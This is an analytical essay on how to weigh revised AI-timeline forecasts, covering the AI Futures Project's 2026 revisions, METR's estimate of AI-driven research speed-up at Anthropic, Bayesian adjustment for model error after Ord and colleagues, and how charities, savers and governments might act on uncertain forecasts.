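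Kokotajlo's dates had moved later four times in a row, starting in February 2025, and then earlier three times. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of his next revision, because he should already have made any change he can predict. Seven coin tosses would switch between heads and tails at most once about 11% of the time, so this pattern is only a hint that he adjusts too little at each step. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complains that forecasters in general should have made a large part of the November change months earlier, when OpenAI and Anthropic were already describing a faster pace.

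### Evidence and judgement

The AI Futures Project's reasons for the April change include both measurements and judgements. METR had switched to its larger set of tasks, on which the trend was faster, and the results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast growth seen since 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. The data clearly supported shorter estimates, though other forecasters might have shortened theirs by less.

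Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. No measurement required this change. METR can estimate the length of the tasks an AI can complete, but nobody has yet observed the horizon at which an AI can replace a coding staff.

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much each change mattered. It starts from 1.5 hours, the record 80% horizon in mid-April 2026, and counts a year of work as 2,000 hours.

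| Change | Doublings needed | Months per doubling | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 5.5 | 66 |
| Faster doubling | 12.0 | 4 | 48 |
| Lower requirement | 10.4 | 5.5 | 57 |
| Both | 10.4 | 4 | 42 |

The faster doubling alone brings the forecast date forward by 18 months, the lower requirement alone by nine, and the two together by 24. So roughly a third of the change comes from Kokotajlo's judgement about the requirement. These totals won't match the project's published dates, because its actual model also includes accelerating growth and many other factors.

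Opus 4.6 influenced the forecast twice, first as a point on the trend and then as the reason for lowering the requirement. That could be justified if the system was more useful than its time horizon suggested. The April post mentions some evidence of this, including that Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release. But it gives no rule for converting revenue or impressiveness into a time horizon, so a reader can't tell why the required horizon was one year instead of two.

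The November revision also depends on a judgement. METR measured the 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, but guessed that AI had caused 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the resulting AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 puts Anthropic five months ahead of AI 2027. If AI had caused only half of the increase, the speed-up would be 1.45 and Anthropic would be on the scenario's schedule.

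METR also said it wouldn't be surprised if the true overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Applying the 80% share to that range gives an AI-driven speed-up of 1.24 to 2.6. The bottom of that range is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic made it redact also had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remain very uncertain about how to put it together. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded that AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

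### A good revision predicts something new

A forecaster can always adjust a model until it fits the latest observation. A revision deserves more trust if it also predicts something that was unlikely under the old version, and if that prediction can be checked well before the main event the model forecasts.

Kokotajlo's lower requirement doesn't meet this standard yet. At a horizon of ten hours, an observer would see the same things whether an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one year or three. He could have made the change testable by stating what else it implies. For instance, if AI is more useful at each horizon than he had thought, he might predict that companies will hand over half of their coding projects to AI by the time the 80% horizon reaches a week.

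The uplift method does better, but someone would have to choose the measurement in advance. On Kokotajlo's numbers, uplift should reach 3 by January 2027, 5 by June, 9 by November and 12 in early 2028. Anthropic staff already report an average gain of 12 from their most capable internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These self-reports are weak evidence, and they concern all of an employee's work. A forecaster who could choose between them and a controlled trial after the event could declare the forecast either far too slow or about right.

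The model behind the August update also made a clear prediction. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, which gave the earliest dates, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 was less than 4%. If METR's estimate is right, the prediction was badly wrong. Its authors deserve credit for publishing a model that let them calculate that figure, and for reporting the failure themselves within days. Few of their critics have published anything that could be shown to be wrong as clearly.

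The November post gives several new dates for a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI can do | Late 2027 |
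| Growth in the productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The first method was to run the existing model many times and discard every run that didn't have a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May pushed the predicted date later, because the remaining runs grew more slowly.

Filtering the runs makes sense if the model is sound and events took one of its less likely paths, but a surprise this large is also evidence that the model is unsound. Suppose a reader had put a 60% chance on the model being sound, and thought the speed-up had a 4% chance if it was and a 20% chance if it wasn't. Multiplying the prior odds of 3 to 2 by the likelihood ratio of 4/20 gives odds of 0.3 to 1, or a 23% chance that the model is sound. Lifland and colleagues seem to share this worry, since they looked for flaws in the model that might explain the miss. They reached no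 strong conclusions, so the February date comes from a model whose miss they haven't explained.

The November revision still needs a prediction that outsiders can check before the AI researcher is due. Redwood Research asked the same of Anthropic in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all but said a more precise one with intermediate steps would have been better. The revision could predict that Anthropic's index will keep rising at least 1.9 times as fast as before until the summer of 2027. If Anthropic was mainly catching up with its rivals, its progress should slow before then.

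### Allowing for the chance that the model is wrong

Once a reader has a revised forecast and some idea of its record, the next problem is how much it should change their own estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out the arithmetic for catastrophic risks, using fears about the Large Hadron Collider as their main case. A calculation gives the probability of an event on the assumption that the calculation is sound. To get the probability itself, one has to include the chance that it isn't:

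P(E) = P(E|M) P(M) + P(E|not M) (1 − P(M))

Here E is the event and M is the claim that the model is sound. P(M) is the weight the reader gives the model, P(E|M) is the model's own probability for the event, and P(E|not M) is the reader's best estimate without it.

Suppose the model's probability that AI research will be automated by some date is 40%, the reader's own estimate without the model is 10%, and the reader gives the model a weight of 0.3. The reader's combined estimate is then 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 19%.

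Ord and colleagues require a sound model only to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question, as Newton's mechanics is for most engineering. A model of AI progress could be adequate for predicting whether a milestone will arrive in the 2020s or the 2040s, but not whether it will arrive in 2027 or 2029, so the same model can deserve different weights for different questions.

They also suggest estimating the weight in parts. A model can fail because the background theory is wrong, the model is a poor version of a good theory, or someone made a mistake in the calculations. A reader might give a 70% chance to the theory that computing power and AI's own research drive progress, a 50% chance that the model is an adequate version of that theory, and an 85% chance that its code contains no serious mistake. Multiplying these gives a weight of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.85, or about 0.3.

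The 85% may be too high. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results, and audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in everyday use. Many such errors are harmless, but the bug in the AI 2027 timelines model moved its median by nine months.

The next table shows how the answer changes when the model's own probability stays at 40%.

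| Weight of the model | Estimate without it: 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.5% | 13% | 26.5% |
| 0.3 | 15.5% | 19% | 29.5% |
| 0.6 | 26% | 28% | 34% |

With a weight of 0.3, changing the estimate made without the model from 5% to 25% nearly doubles the answer. The answer depends mainly on that estimate, so a sceptic who has found ten faults in the model still has to justify it. The source of the estimate needs a track record too. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated 18 months of AI progress even more than AI experts had, so a reader who takes the 10% from them might want to raise it. The estimate also shouldn't come from people who got their views from the same model, because the model would then count twice.

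Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures Project's modellers, made an adjustment like this in August. With his settings, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Averaging the model's figures, weighted at 0.75, with estimates of 30% and 50% made without the model, weighted at 0.25, would give the same results. It is unclear whether a model with so short a record deserves that much weight, and the November surprise suggests that 0.75 was too high.

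### How much should successful predictions count?

Successful predictions should increase a model's weight, but less if they all succeeded for the same reason. Suppose three of a model's predictions come true, and each had an 80% chance if the model is sound and 40% if it isn't. If the predictions are independent, each success doubles the odds that the model is sound, so three successes multiply them by eight. A weight of 0.3 (odds of 3 to 7) would rise to 0.77 (odds of 24 to 7). In the earlier example, this would raise the probability of automated research from 19% to 33%.

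If all three predictions were about data centres and were certain to succeed or fail together, depending on whether companies kept spending, they would count as a single success. The odds would become 6 to 7, the weight would rise only to 0.46, and the probability would rise to 24%. Most real cases fall between this and full independence. Seven of the 15 claims in the first grading of AI 2027 concerned computing power, so they should count as far fewer than seven successes.

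Agreement between methods needs the same care. The three methods whose agreement encouraged Kokotajlo in August all used his guesses and the same simulation of AI progress. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they had mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing their inputs. (Lifland had looked at the simplified uplift model first.) Three months later the authors decided that progress had been much faster than the model implied.

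### Doubt can make a risk larger

Distrusting a model's forecast of early AI is a reason to expect AI later only if the probability of early AI estimated without the model is lower than the model's. People who distrust such a forecast often conclude that AI will come later anyway. If the model's probability is 2% and the estimate without it is 10%, giving the model a weight of 0.3 produces 7.6%, almost four times the model's figure.

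*Probing the Improbable* gives the example of a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues note that allowing for a flawed argument makes a trivial difference when the argument is this reliable and the event is fairly likely, changing 10% to about 10.001%. Models of AI progress are far less reliable than that, so the possibility of a flaw matters for likely events as well as rare ones.

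The August forecast shows why the direction matters. A reader who gave the model a weight of 0.7, and otherwise saw a 15% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7, would have raised the model's 4% estimate to 7.3%. The speed-up would still have seemed unlikely, but doubting the model would have moved the reader closer to what METR reported.

In August, Lifland instead made his dates later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes, as he had in 2025, though by less this time. The adjustment seems to have improved his 2025 forecast, but if METR is right about Anthropic, it made the August one worse. A forecaster who doesn't know which way a model is wrong should widen the range at both ends instead of only moving the middle.

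### Four ways to use a forecast

Two people can agree that the probability is 19% and still disagree about what to do with it.

The builders of these models think explicit forecasts are the best guide available, because other people can grade them and find mistakes in them. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland argues that working through specific hypotheses is valuable even when each one is unlikely. The AI Futures Project also treats grading as an extra forecasting method, and only concrete predictions can be graded.

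Suppose a charity can fund one of two safety projects. One takes three years and is worth 10 units if it finishes before AI can do all AI research. The other takes nine months and is worth 4 units on the same condition. The chances of finishing in time are invented but loosely follow the project's forecasts.

| Forecast the charity uses | AI arrives before the long project ends | Before the short one ends | Value of the long project | Value of the short one |
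|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 55% | 10% | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| November 2026 | 80% | 35% | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| November, at a weight of 0.5 | 50% | 19% | 5.0 | 3.2 |

The last row uses 20% and 3% as the estimates without the model. A charity that fully trusted the builders would fund the long project in August and the short one in November. If it gave the November forecast half weight, it would keep funding the long one. The builders could fairly say that forecasts should change decisions when evidence arrives, but forecasts that move this much are better suited to decisions the charity can reverse. It might therefore fund the long project in stages and ask for usable results after nine months.

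titotal, the physicist who found the errors in the AI 2027 timelines model, thinks that weak models shouldn't guide important life decisions, and recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Such decisions do come up. In February 2024 Kokotajlo wrote, about some money, that he expected to need it within three years, because by then the chance of AGI would be about 50%. Two years later his median was December 2030.

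A 25-year-old might think about giving up saving for retirement because they expect AI to make savings worthless or unnecessary soon. Saving $5,000 a year for ten years at 5% above inflation, then leaving the money for another 30, would produce about $270,000 in today's money. Stopping would free $50,000 to spend over those ten years. Someone who keeps saving loses some spending money if AI transforms everything by 2030, but someone who stops for the full ten years is $270,000 poorer at 65 if it doesn't. Under titotal's rule, this person would keep saving and prepare for early AI by, for example, learning skills that are useful either way.

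The builders are right that ordinary plans also assume something about when AI will arrive, but that is not a reason to take the option with the worse downside. Even Mowshowitz, who criticised titotal and takes AI arriving in 2027 very seriously, wrote in November that a plan which fails if things take longer is not a good plan. He says the same of plans that assume there is plenty of time, so by his standard a saver who ignores AI completely doesn't have a good plan either.

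The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who set out their wider view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), are more sceptical. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide government policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes or a tested theory of how they happen, so the probabilities rest on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm, including unforeseen ones.

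A hypothetical government is choosing between restricting the release of open AI models and improving its hospitals' computer security. The restrictions would cost the economy $100 billion and might prevent a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, so they are worthwhile if the chance of that catastrophe is above 1%. But Joe Carlsmith's reviewers gave estimates of the risk from power-seeking AI that ranged from far below 1% to above 75%, so the calculation could support either choice. Better hospital security might cost $1 billion and prevent $1.5 billion of damage from ordinary criminals, so it would pay for itself even if the catastrophe never came.

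This is a good reason to secure the hospitals first, but it doesn't settle what to do about the restrictions. A government that decides against them is in effect judging that the probability is below 1%. It would also need some view of the odds to decide how many billions to spend on resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor may disagree with the builders less in practice than it sounds. The AI Futures Project has listed an essay on what *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* have in common, and has called for people to test policy proposals against concrete scenarios. A policy that fails in several plausible scenarios needs fixing, whatever the probability of each.

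At RAND, Sarma and colleagues take a position between these positions. They want governments to prepare for plausible scenarios before anyone agrees on the odds, and to have plans that officials can change, with triggers for reconsidering them set in advance. Two of their example triggers are AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They would match each action to the relevant evidence, basing help for workers on actual job losses and safety measures on what AI can do.

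A detailed model can help an agency choose a trigger for acting even if the agency doesn't believe the model's dates. Suppose a security agency would need a year to hire specialists and build secure facilities for dealing with very powerful AI. It writes the plan now, because planning costs little, and waits for a trigger before hiring and building. The trigger has to come at least a year before the agency needs the facilities. In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives only ten months after the superhuman coder, so an agency that waited for the coder would be two months late. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the gap would be just over 13 months, which is barely enough. The agency should therefore choose an earlier trigger, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks.

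The agency also has to be able to detect the trigger. AI's share of research is mostly visible only inside the companies, and KSL reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated how much progress had sped up. An official who relied on that report might have reacted months late. Sarma and colleagues recommend that companies track this automation in a standard way and find ways to share the results.

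If the most alarmed forecasters are right, an agency that needs a year to prepare would not have enough time left after any trigger. Lifland said in November that he was very worried humans might lose control of their future within three to twelve months. Sarma and colleagues accept that much of the preparation they describe could come too late if AGI arrives that soon. An agency that gives this even a modest chance should start hiring now, because hiring takes longest and the specialists would still be useful if Lifland is wrong.
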